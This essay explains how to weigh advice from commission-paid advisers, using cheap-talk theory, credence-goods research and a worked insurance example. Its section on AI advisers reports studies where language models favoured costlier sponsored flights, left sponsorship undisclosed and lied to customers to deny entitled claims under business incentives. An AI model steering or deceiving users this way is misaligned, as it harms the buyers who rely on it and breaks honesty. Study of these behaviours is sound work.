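# When to follow and when to check advice from an adviser paid by commission

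## The decision and the example used throughout

People often act on the recommendation of someone who knows more than they do and who earns money if they take it, such as a fund salesman or a mechanic who wants to replace a part. The *adviser* is the better-informed party, human or AI. The *decision-maker* chooses what to do and bears the result. A *commission* is a payment the adviser receives only if the decision-maker chooses a particular option. The two have *misaligned incentives* when the adviser gains from some choices that are bad for the decision-maker. The decision-maker can follow the recommendation, refuse it, or *check* it, which means paying to find out whether it is right before acting. Much of this vocabulary comes from economists, who have worked on versions of the problem since the 1970s.

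In a typical case, an insurance buyer asks an adviser whether to take the basic policy or the premium one, and the adviser earns a commission only on the premium policy. The buyer asks because she cannot judge the policies herself, so she is also badly placed to judge the advice. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) starts from the same difficulty. Many consumers struggle to evaluate complex financial products, so advice could help them a lot, but conflicts of interest can leave them worse off than if they had not asked, especially if they are not wary enough.

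A shopping assistant built on a language model can be in the same position as the insurance adviser. Shopify, which provides software for online stores, offers developers of such assistants a commission on the purchases they bring in. Under the preview terms in Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements*, a developer earns 0.3% of an order that follows a shopper's click on a promoted product within seven days. Among promoted products, this flat rate gives the developer an incentive to favour only the more expensive ones. The extra commission that individual merchants can add creates a stronger incentive. Shopify's documentation gives the example of a further 1.5%, which would raise the developer's income on a $100 pair of running shoes from 30 cents to $1.80. The documentation described this extra commission as a future feature, but stores could add it by 30 October, according to Manic (2026)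 in *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent*.

Advertising alone does not put an assistant in this position. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ads that are labeled and separate from the answer, and OpenAI's help pages say that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the responses. If that separation holds, buying an ad does not tilt the answer toward the advertiser's product.

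Shopify also instructs developers to tell shoppers, before they act on a promoted result, that the developer may earn a commission. This is *disclosure*, which means telling the decision-maker that the adviser has a financial interest. The shopper can learn from it that a motive exists, but not whether that motive has biased the recommendation.

### Two reasons for doubt

A recommendation can be wrong because the adviser is mistaken or because the adviser gains from misleading the buyer. The buyer loses the same amount either way, but needs different precautions against each.

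An adviser who makes honest mistakes will recommend the premium policy to some people who don't need it and the basic policy to some who need the premium one. Qualifications or a good score on a test of accuracy are evidence against such mistakes. They are not evidence about whether the adviser misleads people deliberately, because that also requires knowing the right answer. Deliberate errors favor the policy that earns the adviser more commission, so a recommendation of the basic policy, which costs the adviser money, deserves more belief than a recommendation of the premium one. An adviser who expects to be checked will probably also make fewer deliberate errors. Honest mistakes will fall much less, except those that come from laziness.

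### What a costless message can convey

The adviser's recommendation is, to a first approximation, *cheap talk*, a message that does not directly affect anyone's payoff and that the listener cannot verify from the message itself. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can be useful even when the speaker has a stake, because people respond to them, and a speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's loses when the listener acts on a falsehood.

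Farrell and Rabin use the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, that thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to match the job to her ability. If Sally is also happier in the job that fits, she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. Her claim then carries no information, and Rayco has to rely on its prior odds. With their numbers, Rayco gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. A high-ability Sally loses too, because nothing she can say distinguishes her from a low-ability Sally.

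In most advice, the interests of the adviser and the person advised are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They showed that the further the two parties' interests diverge, the less a costless message can convey, though it still conveys something when the divergence is moderate. The adviser in effect reports only which of a few intervals the truth lies in.

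Suppose the right amount of insurance cover for a client is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The client wants exactly that much cover, but the adviser wants her to buy *b* more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the amount she buys and the amount that side wants. If the client took precise figures at face value, the adviser would add *b* to every figure. If she subtracted something to compensate, the adviser would add that too, so she can't rely on precise figures. Vague advice can still be informative, because the only exaggeration available may be so large that the adviser prefers to tell the truth.

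Suppose *b* = 0.12. The adviser can say "modest cover", which the client understands to mean that she needs between 0 and 0.26, or "substantial cover", which means between 0.26 and 1. She knows only the range, so she buys its midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63. If she needs 0.20, the adviser would like her to buy 0.32. "Modest" would leave her 0.19 below that amount and "substantial" would put her 0.31 above it, so he says "modest", which is true. If she needs exactly 0.26, he would like her to buy 0.38. The boundary is at 0.26 because 0.38 is 0.25 from either purchase, which makes him indifferent between the two statements.

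With more than two intervals, each is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so the language gets vaguer in the direction the adviser wants to push. The largest possible number of intervals, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the results for four levels of bias:

| Adviser's bias *b* | Most intervals a costless message can distinguish |
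|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |

From *b* = 0.25 upward only one interval remains, so the adviser's message tells the client nothing. The adviser has no reason to want this. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the adviser learns the client's situation, both parties expect to do best with the finest set of intervals available. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) identified incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

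The result gives an upper limit on what talk can achieve when both parties reason correctly about each other. There is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, although Farrell and Rabin think it absurd where the parties share a language and have no reason to lie. In their account, people start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Some people don't ask this, and *The Economics of Advice* (2011), a cheap-talk model meant to guide the regulation of retail finance, allows for that by making the investor's strategic sophistication uncertain. Speakers also depart from the theory. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and the AI models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested revealed far more than the theory predicts.

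A commission on a single product is a harsher case than the one with intervals. The insurance adviser wants to sell the premium policy whatever the client needs, just as the second Sally wants the demanding job. If lying carried no penalty and nobody checked, an adviser who cared only about money would always recommend the premium policy, and the buyer would learn nothing from the recommendation. For the advice to be informative, something outside the conversation has to penalize lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the cheap-talk tradition with one in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. An adviser who can lie but faces a penalty if a check exposes the lie falls between the two.

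### Why experience may not teach the buyer

Buyers learn about many products by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the standard classification of goods. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose characteristics are well known. Clothes are search goods, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after a repair is done and paid for.

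Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a leaking car cooler to distinguish three ways a customer can lose. If the mechanic replaces the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, he has *overtreated*, meaning he has sold a more expensive service than the problem requires. If he fits only a gasket and the leak returns, he has *undertreated*. If he fits a gasket and bills for a cooler, he has *overcharged*. The car runs well after overtreatment or overcharging, so the owner may never find out. Overcharging only transfers money from the owner to the mechanic, at least in the short run, whereas overtreatment also wastes the difference between what the bigger job cost and what it was worth.

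The same review treats financial and insurance advice as a credence good, and cites undercover studies in which advisers favored the products that paid them. It also describes conditions under which prices alone would keep an expert honest. When customers can at least verify which service they received, competition can push the expert toward earning the same profit on every service, so he has no reason to prefer one. A commission on only the premium product departs directly from this equal-profit condition.

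Only some of the products that shopping assistants sell are credence goods in the full sense. A runner will discover within a week if her shoes pinch, but she will probably never discover whether she needed the supplement or the extended warranty.

### Calibrated trust

A buyer needs *calibrated trust*, which means following, checking or refusing advice, whichever has the lowest expected cost on the evidence available. If she distrusts every adviser on commission, she will turn down products that suit her, and if she checks everything, she will spend time and money on many checks that only confirm what she was told. Expected cost is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, plus the cost of any check. This *check cost*, also called the audit cost, includes time and delay as well as money.

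By this standard, a buyer can make two errors. *Overtrust* is following a recommendation when checking or refusing has a lower expected cost. *Excessive checking* is paying for a check that costs more than its expected benefit. That benefit, called the *value of information*, is the reduction in expected loss from the check, before subtracting the check's cost. The outcome does not show whether a buyer made either error, because a recommendation that was worth following can still lead to a loss, and a check that was not worth its cost can still catch a lie.

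Most shoppers still verify an AI assistant's recommendation before buying, especially when the purchase is expensive or concerns their health, according to *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026). They seem right to check more when more is at stake. But we can't tell from this habit alone whether they check the right amount, because that depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong and how much time, effort or money it takes to check.

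### The worked example

A buyer is considering a premium insurance policy. She knows that it suits her with probability 0.4, but not whether it actually does. Buying the policy when it does not suit her costs her 1,000. Refusing it when it does suit her costs her 600, because she goes without cover she needed. Both losses are measured against the right choice, which costs nothing. She can pay 100 to have the recommendation checked, and the check always shows whether the policy suits her.

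The adviser knows whether the policy suits her. He earns 200 if she buys it. If a check exposes a false recommendation he pays a penalty of 300, none of which goes to the buyer, and since the check comes before the purchase he loses the sale too. He always recommends the policy when it suits, and sometimes when it does not. Once he has recommended it, the possible results are these:

| What the buyer does | Policy suits her | Policy does not suit her |
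|---|---|---|
| Follows the recommendation and buys | Buyer loses 0; adviser earns 200 | Buyer loses 1,000; adviser earns 200 |
| Refuses | Buyer loses 600; adviser earns 0 | Buyer loses 0; adviser earns 0 |
| Checks, then acts on the truth | Buyer pays 100; adviser earns 200 | Buyer pays 100; adviser pays 300 |

When the adviser successfully deceives the buyer, he gains 200 and the buyer loses 1,000, leaving the two of them 800 worse off overall. The example also assumes that the adviser is never wrong about the facts, so every false recommendation is deliberate, and the buyer can trust him when he advises against the premium policy.

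The choice depends only on the proportions between the amounts. Divided by a hundred, they would suit a shopping assistant whose developer earns $2, roughly the commission on a $111 order at the 1.8% rate in Shopify's illustration. The penalty fits this case less well, because Shopify takes back the commission if the shopper returns the goods, but its earnings rules list no additional fine.

Two measures of the adviser's falsehoods are easy to confuse. Of a hundred such buyers, the policy suits forty, and the adviser recommends it to all forty. He also recommends it to some of the other sixty, and the fraction of those sixty who receive this false recommendation is his *false-recommendation rate*. The *wrong share* is the fraction of all his recommendations of the policy that are false, so its denominator includes the forty buyers he served well. The false-recommendation rate describes the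 adviser's conduct, but a buyer who has received a recommendation needs the wrong share.

Two more terms matter if the adviser sees many clients. The *audit rate* is the probability that any given recommendation will be checked. The *reputation record* is the history of his past recommendations and what anyone found out about them. For a credence good, this record may include few findings, because a client who never checked may have nothing to report.

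The example specifies every number except the false-recommendation rate. An adviser who cared only about money would set it by weighing the 200 against the risk of the 300. But in Chung and Harbaugh's experiments on biased recommendations, most subjects showed some limited aversion to lying, which is one reason to expect an adviser to mislead some of the sixty but not all of them. The buyer can't observe the adviser's scruples or calculations, and so has to estimate the rate.

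## Estimating how far the commission bends the advice

To estimate that rate, the buyer can begin by listing what the adviser earns from each of her choices and working out what he would recommend if he cared only about his earnings. In the worked example, he earns 200 from the premium policy and nothing otherwise, so without checks he would recommend that policy to everyone. Sixty in every hundred of those recommendations would be wrong, so the buyer's odds would be no better than before she asked.

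The list should give commissions in money, because percentages can hide most of the difference. In life insurance, for example, a term policy pays out only if the client dies while it runs, whereas whole life and endowment policies add a savings plan and cost far more. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, report that one Indian bank capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for policies with savings and 25% for term policies. For 500,000 rupees of cover, India's largest insurer charged 25,186 rupees a year for an endowment policy and 2,767 for a term policy. At the bank's maximum rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the endowment policy, nearly thirteen times as much as the 690 from the term policy.

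A recommendation's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the adviser is to make it when it is true than when it is false. If the adviser in the worked example recommends the premium policy to every buyer it suits and to a quarter of those it does not, he is four times as likely to recommend it to a buyer it suits as to one it does not. A recommendation of the basic policy is much stronger evidence, because making it costs him 200.

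Real advisers also sometimes recommend the cheaper product because they would rather earn a small commission than lose the sale. Anagol and colleagues sent trained shoppers to insurance agents and found that the agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include a term policy in their advice if the shopper said they had heard that term insurance was good. Agents responded about as strongly to this remark as to a statement of what the shopper needed. A low-commission recommendation is therefore weaker evidence when it repeats what the buyer has just said, and she will probably learn more if she keeps her preference to herself until the adviser has made a recommendation.

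### When a commission improves the advice

The list should also include what the adviser loses from a bad sale. He may lose later business, pay a fine or dislike misleading people. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, model an adviser who weighs such a loss against a commission, and show that the commission sometimes improves his advice. A 2010 working paper of the same name contains the full mathematics.

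A client must choose between a premium product and a basic one. Her adviser examines her circumstances and estimates the probability *q* that the premium product suits her. He earns a commission *t* if she buys it, and he loses *ρ* if she ends up with the wrong product. Recommending the premium product is worth *t* − (1 − *q*)*ρ* to him and recommending the basic one is worth −*qρ*, so he prefers to recommend the premium product whenever *q* is above 1/2 − *t*/(2*ρ*).

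Without a commission this threshold is one half, so he recommends whichever product is more likely to suit her. A commission of 200, as in the worked example, lowers the threshold by an amount that depends on what a bad sale costs him:

| Adviser's loss *ρ* from a wrong product | He recommends the premium product when the chance that it suits her is above |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
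| 500 | 30% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 200 or less | 0% (he always recommends it) |

A commission can also help the client by increasing the adviser's effort, which the client cannot see. Suppose the premium product suits 40% of clients. An adviser without a commission who does no work will recommend the basic product to everyone and be right 60% of the time. He has reason to investigate a client only if he might find something that changes his recommendation. A commission lowers his threshold, the probability above which he recommends the premium product, from 50% toward 40%. Weaker evidence can then change his recommendation, so he has more reason to look for it. His effort is greatest when the threshold is exactly 40%. If the commission rises further, he starts to favor the premium product before investigating, and his effort falls until, at *t* = *ρ*, he learns nothing and recommends the premium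 product to everyone.

A small commission reduces accuracy very little, because it changes the advice only for clients for whom the two products are almost equally likely to be right. The extra effort it prompts improves the advice for many more clients. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore find that a slightly biased adviser is the most informative. In the 40% case, the best commission leaves the threshold between 40% and 50%. A commission of 200 could be the right size only if a wrong product cost the adviser more than 1,000.

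Whether the market arrives at such a commission depends on how wary the customers are. Even if wary customers can't see the commission, they infer from a high product price that the adviser is earning a lot from it. They then discount his advice and will pay less for the product and the advice together. The seller and the adviser therefore bear the cost of any excessive bias, and in the model they settle on the commission that gives the largest total benefit to everyone involved.

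A naive customer believes the threshold is 50% whatever the adviser earns, so she underestimates how often he will tell her to buy the premium product. The seller can take advantage of this by raising that product's price, passing the increase to the adviser as commission, and charging nothing up front for the advice. The customer accepts because the advice seems free and she expects to pay the high price less often than she will. If the adviser has little to lose from a bad sale, his advice becomes worthless. The published abstract describes high prices and commissions in this case as "a tool of exploitation".

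A commission, even a high one, is therefore not proof of bad advice. In the model, the highest commissions are on products that suit few people, even when customers are wary, because an adviser would otherwise not bother to find out who those people are. A large commission is more worrying when the advice is free and the adviser would lose little from a bad sale. In the worked example, the commission has no such benefit, because the adviser knows from the start whether the policy suits the buyer. When the adviser's information is fixed, the best commission in the model is zero.

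Some evidence suggests that real customers are closer to the naive kind. Inderst and Ottaviani cite data from a German bank, where customers who said they relied heavily on advice bought a larger share of the securities that the bank rewarded its advisers for selling.

### Evidence on human advisers

The Indian insurance agents behaved much like an adviser who recommends the premium product to everyone. Anagol and colleagues had shoppers follow scripts and ask agents for a specific recommendation. In sixty pilot visits, shoppers described needs that term insurance would meet, and agents gave the right advice in 9% of the visits. In the main experiment, when term insurance was most suitable for the shopper, 5% of agents recommended only a term policy and 74% recommended only whole life. When agents did respond to a shopper's need for term insurance, they mainly recommended a term policy in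 addition to whole life.

Bad advice is unusually easy to identify in this study, because the savings policies were poor value for almost anyone able to save elsewhere. A customer who bought the term policy described earlier, and put the difference in premiums into government savings certificates paying 8%, would have had more cover in every year than the endowment policy offered. After 25 years, the savings alone would have been worth 50% more than the endowment policy. The best argument for whole life is that it forces people to save, but shoppers who needed term insurance ruled this reason out by saying they wanted cover at a low cost.

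All the agents in the experiment worked on commission, and some may not have understood the products, so it does not prove that commissions caused the bad advice. Two other results suggest that money mattered. When the regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy from July 2010, they shifted toward recommending other policies whose commissions were higher and still hidden. And when a shopper who needed term insurance but leaned toward whole life mentioned talking to a rival agent, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include a term policy, which they otherwise very rarely did.

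Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied an American market in which cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical convertible bonds were on sale at the same time. Customers often bought the expensive version, and brokers typically earned twice the fee for selling it. Suitability cannot explain these purchases, because nobody has a reason to choose the expensive version. In Egan's 2014 working paper, the fees differed by 1.12 percentage points, and customers bought more of the expensive bonds than of the cheap ones. The bonds ran for one year and their issuers paid the brokers, according to a summary by Alpha Architect (2020), an investment firm.

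*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found a similar pattern in variable annuities, a retirement product on which brokers' commissions ranged from zero to more than 10% of the customer's payment. Brokers earned more on annuities with higher expenses and more complaints. Sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. These sales data cover real purchases but do not show what the broker said, so they cannot provide a false-recommendation rate.

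Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar audited financial advisers in the United States. According to Anagol and colleagues' summary, the advisers favored actively managed funds and tended to go along with clients' mistaken preferences. A larger European study sent mystery shoppers to advisers in 27 countries and classed almost 60% of the advice as unsuitable. That figure is hard to use because the study counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky, yet under standard financial theory, most people should hold some shares.

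Laboratory experiments measure the false-recommendation rate directly, because the experimenter knows what each client needs. Huck, Lünser and colleagues (2016), in *Medical insurance and free choice of physician shape patient overtreatment*, had 224 students in Copenhagen play physicians and patients, although the instructions called them advisers and clients. Each market had three physicians and five patients and ran for thirty rounds. A patient's problem had a two-in-three chance of being mild and was otherwise severe, and only the physician knew which it was. A physician earned 10 for a mild treatment and 17 for a severe one. A patient with a mild problem ended the round with 10 after the mild treatment but only 3 after the severe one, and never learned whether the severe treatment had been necessary.

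A physician who cared only about money and ignored reputation would overtreat every time. Huck and colleagues compared this baseline with markets in which patients could choose their physician, markets with insurance, and markets with both:

| Market | Patients who consulted a physician | Overtreatment when the problem was mild |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.7% | 26.3% |
| Free choice of physician | 54.7% | 7.2% |
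| Insurance | 55.3% | 70.9% |
| Insurance and free choice | 83.1% | 34.2% |

An unnecessary severe treatment earned physicians an extra 7 in every market, with or without insurance. But when patients were insured, all five shared the cost, so the one who received the treatment had little reason to avoid a physician who overtreated. Huck and colleagues attribute the rise to patients becoming less wary. Some physicians may also have felt easier about overtreating when five people shared the loss. Either way, a list of the adviser's earnings should also note who pays. A mechanic's customer should expect worse advice if the mechanic knows that an insurer will pay the bill.

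The fall to 7.2% cannot be attributed to choice alone, because patients who could choose their physician could also see how many others had chosen each one. Overtreatment in the experiment also moved money from patient to physician without any loss, whereas a false recommendation in the worked example destroys 800. People who dislike waste might therefore mislead less often in the example than in the laboratory.

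Rates in other trades vary just as much. *Searching for Treatment* (Obradovits and Plaickner, 2020) cites findings that 28% of dentists in one field experiment recommended unnecessary treatment, 45% of taxi drivers in another took needless detours, and 4.5% of German car repairs involved overcharging or overtreatment. For the sixty buyers in the worked example whom the policy does not suit, the laboratory baseline would mean about 16 false recommendations, the insured rate about 43, and the Indian rate as many as 57. Because the rates vary so much, a general average would be of little use to the buyer, who needs a figure from a trade that resembles her adviser's in how advisers earn their money, what they lose if caught and who bears the cost.

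### Evidence on AI advisers

When the adviser is a language model, the company that runs it receives the commission, and the payment affects the advice only if the company acts on it, for example by instructing the model, training it, or choosing which products it has access to.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The company's background instructions told the models to prioritize certain airlines that paid it commission. The wording was a suggestion, so a model could follow it or put the customer first. The customer asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from, one of them sponsored and almost twice as expensive. The cheaper flight was always better for the customer, so the share of sponsored recommendations is in effect a false-recommendation rate.

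Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual figures are already out of date, but the spread between them shows that a rate measured on one company's model is a poor guide to another's.

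The models' recommendations also varied with the customer's apparent wealth. They recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time on average when details in the request, such as an occupation, suggested a well-off customer, and 48.6% of the time when the details suggested a poorer one. Reasoning before answering widened the gap, mainly by raising the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points. A wealthy customer may mind the higher fare less, but she gets no extra benefit from paying it.

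In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models the commission rate (1%, 10% or 20%) and how much money the customer had. The models responded fairly consistently to the customer's wealth and much less consistently to the commission rate. A larger commission is a reason to expect more bias from a human adviser, but it may make little difference to a model working from a fixed instruction. It does, however, give the company more reason to write a stronger instruction.

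When a customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to say that it was sponsored 65% of the time on average, and they left out its price 21% of the time. The models rarely lied, however, and Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

Two other studies from 2026 looked directly at false statements. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes a test of 18 models as customer-service agents in 112 cases, on matters such as refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. Each model first answered a neutral question to establish that it knew what the customer was entitled to, so a later false denial could not be an honest mistake. It then dealt with the customer under a private business objective that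 favored denying the claim. The instructions did not mention lying.

On average, the models lied in about a quarter of cases where the customer was entitled to something. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. When the instructions explicitly told the models to deny the claim and invent a reason, the average rose to about 69%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still hardly lied, but Gemini 2.5 Flash went from roughly one case in eight to seven in eight, so how honest it was when it only had an incentive to lie was a poor guide to what it would do when told to.

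The June 2026 cheap-talk benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues gives more favorable results. Eight models played the adviser in the game behind the previous section's insurance example, where the adviser's best strategy in theory is to be vague. Instead, the models announced almost exactly the true number plus their own bias. With a bias of 0.12, if the client needed 0.20, a model would announce about 0.32. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

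A client who knows the size of the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, so exaggerating gains the adviser nothing, but a client who does not know it buys too much. Clients also cannot make this correction when the advice is simply "buy the premium policy", because there is no number to adjust. The models were capable of strategy. When a hint told the reasoning models how many intervals to use, they gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, so different training or instructions could change how they behave.

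*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined ordinary conversations in which nobody had told the assistant to sell anything. In 279 requests for purchase advice to older GPT models, 63 first replies contained wording that recommended something, and none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". The assistants therefore did not push customers toward a checkout, but their recommendations could still have been biased, since an adviser can steer a buyer without such phrases.

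Tannenbaum also gave a small model, GPT-5-nano, five invented shopping cases, with and without an instruction to act as a sales representative. The instruction raised the number of replies proposing a next step from two to five, but the model picked the right product in three cases either way. In one case, a buyer said they might outgrow their office after six months, and the model with the sales instruction recommended a 24-month contract. Five cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to Javo, a specialist sales agent, so it gains if merchants conclude that general assistants cannot sell.

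### Why the AI results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as bad behavior. A model can favor a sponsor's product without stating a falsehood, as most did when booking flights. A good score on a test of lying is therefore weak evidence that a model's recommendations are neutral. GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored flight half the time, while its successor GPT-5.5 told no lies to customers under a business incentive. The newer model may be more honest, but a single model could also produce both results.

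Instructions account for another large part. The assistants in Tannenbaum's historical conversations were not working for a seller, the flight assistants had a request to favor sponsors, and the customer-service agents had a company objective and, in some runs, an order to lie. In the customer-service test, bias rose sharply when agents had explicit orders. Wu and colleagues found that instructions could also reduce bias, often but not reliably. When told to consider only the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

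The studies also presented the models with different payoffs. In the cheap-talk benchmark, the model saw a formula and had no employer, product or customer, so the task did not resemble a sales job. The customer-service agents were given a business interest and a customer to refuse. Models may respond to the role as much as to the reward, which would explain why telling them to maximize a payoff had little effect and telling them to deny a claim had a large effect.

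Finally, most of these tests used simulated customers, and none observed a company's complete system. A store can train a model on successful sales conversations or remove cheaper products before the model sees them, and a test of the general-purpose model would not detect either. Tannenbaum cites a company-run field experiment in which Javo, trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, turned engaged visitors into customers 21.6% more often than a general model with the same tools. The experiment measured sales, so some of the additional buyers may have been better off for buying. Still, the result suggests that a buyer dealing with a specialist sales agent should not rely on tests of general models.

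### Finding out what the adviser earns

By late 2026, companies were earning money from AI assistants' recommendations in several ways, and a buyer cannot always tell from an assistant's name which applies. Besides the Shopify commissions and ChatGPT ads already described, assistants on travel and shopping sites recommend what the site sells, and merchants run their own sales agents. A buyer should therefore first find out which company operates the assistant and whether that company earns more from some answers than from others.

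With a human adviser, she can ask what he and his firm will receive if she buys the recommended product, the cheaper one or nothing. She should ask for amounts, and include bonuses and sales targets as well as commissions. She needs to ask about every option because the Indian agents responded to a disclosure rule on one product by recommending others. The law helps in some markets. According to Inderst and Ottaviani, European Union rules have required disclosure of conflicts of interest in the sale of many financial products since 2008. Disclosure may or may not protect buyers, but she only needs the figures here.

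Asking an AI assistant is less reliable. It may not have access to its operator's contracts, and the models in the flight experiment usually didn't disclose sponsorship even when they had that information. The operator's terms, its documentation for developers and merchants, and any "sponsored" labels are better sources. If she cannot find out how the adviser earns money, the cautious assumption is that he earns more from whatever he recommended.

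## Deciding whether to follow, check or refuse one recommendation

Once the buyer has an estimate of the false-recommendation rate, she can turn it into a wrong share and work out what each of her three choices would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the policy suits a buyer like her, and *f* the false-recommendation rate. A fraction *p* of all buyers receive a correct recommendation of the policy and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* receive a false one, so the wrong share *w* is:

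*w* = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the worked example *p* is 0.4. If *f* is 0.5, the adviser makes forty right recommendations of the policy and thirty wrong ones for every hundred buyers, so *w* is 43%. The buyer then multiplies each loss by its probability:

- Following costs *w* × 1,000, or 429.
- Refusing costs (1 − *w*) × 600, or 343.
- Checking costs 100 whatever *w* is, because the check is never wrong.

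She should check the recommendation. If she couldn't, she should refuse it, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong, because a bad purchase would cost her more than missing a good one.

An adviser who misleads half the people he could mislead is still useful to a customer who can check his advice. Without him, her best option is to check the policy herself every time, at a cost of 100. With him, she can believe the 30 recommendations in 100 that go against his financial interest and check only the other 70, so her average cost falls to 70. If she can't check, an adviser who misleads this often is worth nothing to her, because she goes without the policy whatever he recommends.

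Rates from the experiments already described show how the best choice changes with *f*. Each row below supposes that the adviser misleads buyers as often as the physicians did in one of Huck and colleagues' Copenhagen markets, or as often as the Indian insurance agents may have:

| Adviser behaves like | *f* | Wrong share | Following costs | Refusing costs | Best choice if a check costs 100 | Best choice if a check costs 300 |
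|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians whom patients could choose | 0.072 | 10% | 97 | 542 | Follow | Follow |
| Physicians in the baseline market | 0.263 | 28% | 283 | 430 | Check | Follow |
| Physicians with insured patients who could choose | 0.342 | 34% | 339 | 397 | Check | Check |
| Physicians with insured patients who could not choose | 0.709 | 52% | 515 | 291 | Check | Refuse |
| Indian insurance agents | 0.95 | 59% | 588 | 247 | Check | Refuse |

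### When a check is worth its price

A check that is never wrong is better than following the recommendation if it costs less than *w* × 1,000, and better than refusing if it costs less than (1 − *w*) × 600. If the check costs 300, both conditions hold when *w* is between 30% and 50%, or equivalently when *f* is between 0.29 and 0.67. Below that range the buyer should follow the recommendation, and above it she should refuse. If the check costs 100, she should check whenever *f* is above 0.07. She should never refuse without checking at that price, because refusing would cost her 240 on average even if the adviser recommended the policy to everyone.

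The value of information is highest when following and refusing have the same expected cost. In this example, that happens at *f* = 0.4, where *w* is 37.5% and either choice has an expected cost of 375, so even a perfect check is worth no more than 375. A check can save the buyer less if the adviser is more honest than this, because following then costs less, or if he is less honest, because refusing then costs less. Strong suspicion is therefore a poor reason to buy an expensive check. Against an adviser as bad as the Indian agents, she should pay at most 247 for a check, because that is the expected cost of refusing.

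Doctors face the same three options when they decide whether to treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two cutoffs for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. The cutoffs depend on the losses. Malaria can kill a young child and the treatment is fairly cheap, so fever alone justifies treatment in countries where the disease is endemic and no test is available, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains.

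The share of buyers a policy suits matters as much as the adviser's honesty. If the policy suited 80% of buyers instead of 40%, a check costing 100 would be worthwhile only if the adviser's false-recommendation rate exceeded 0.44. If it suited only 10%, that threshold would be about 0.01. The buyer should therefore be most careful with products that few people need, even when she has no particular reason to distrust the adviser.

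### Checks that make mistakes

Few real checks are perfect. Suppose a check costs 100 and catches 80% of wrong recommendations, but never rejects a right one. At *f* = 0.5, 43% of recommendations are wrong, and the check misses 20% of those. Each missed error costs the buyer 1,000, so missed errors cost her 86 on average. Including the check, her expected cost is 186, which is more than the 100 for a perfect check but much less than the 343 for refusing.

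If the check also rejected 10% of right recommendations, she would sometimes turn down a policy that suits her, and the total would rise to 220. In general, a check with price *c* that catches a fraction *s* of wrong recommendations and rejects a fraction *r* of right ones has an expected cost of

*c* + (1 − *s*) × *w* × 1,000 + *r* × (1 − *w*) × 600

provided that she buys when the recommendation passes and refuses when it fails. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out the equivalent sum for a medical test, with a value for each combination of disease and treatment.

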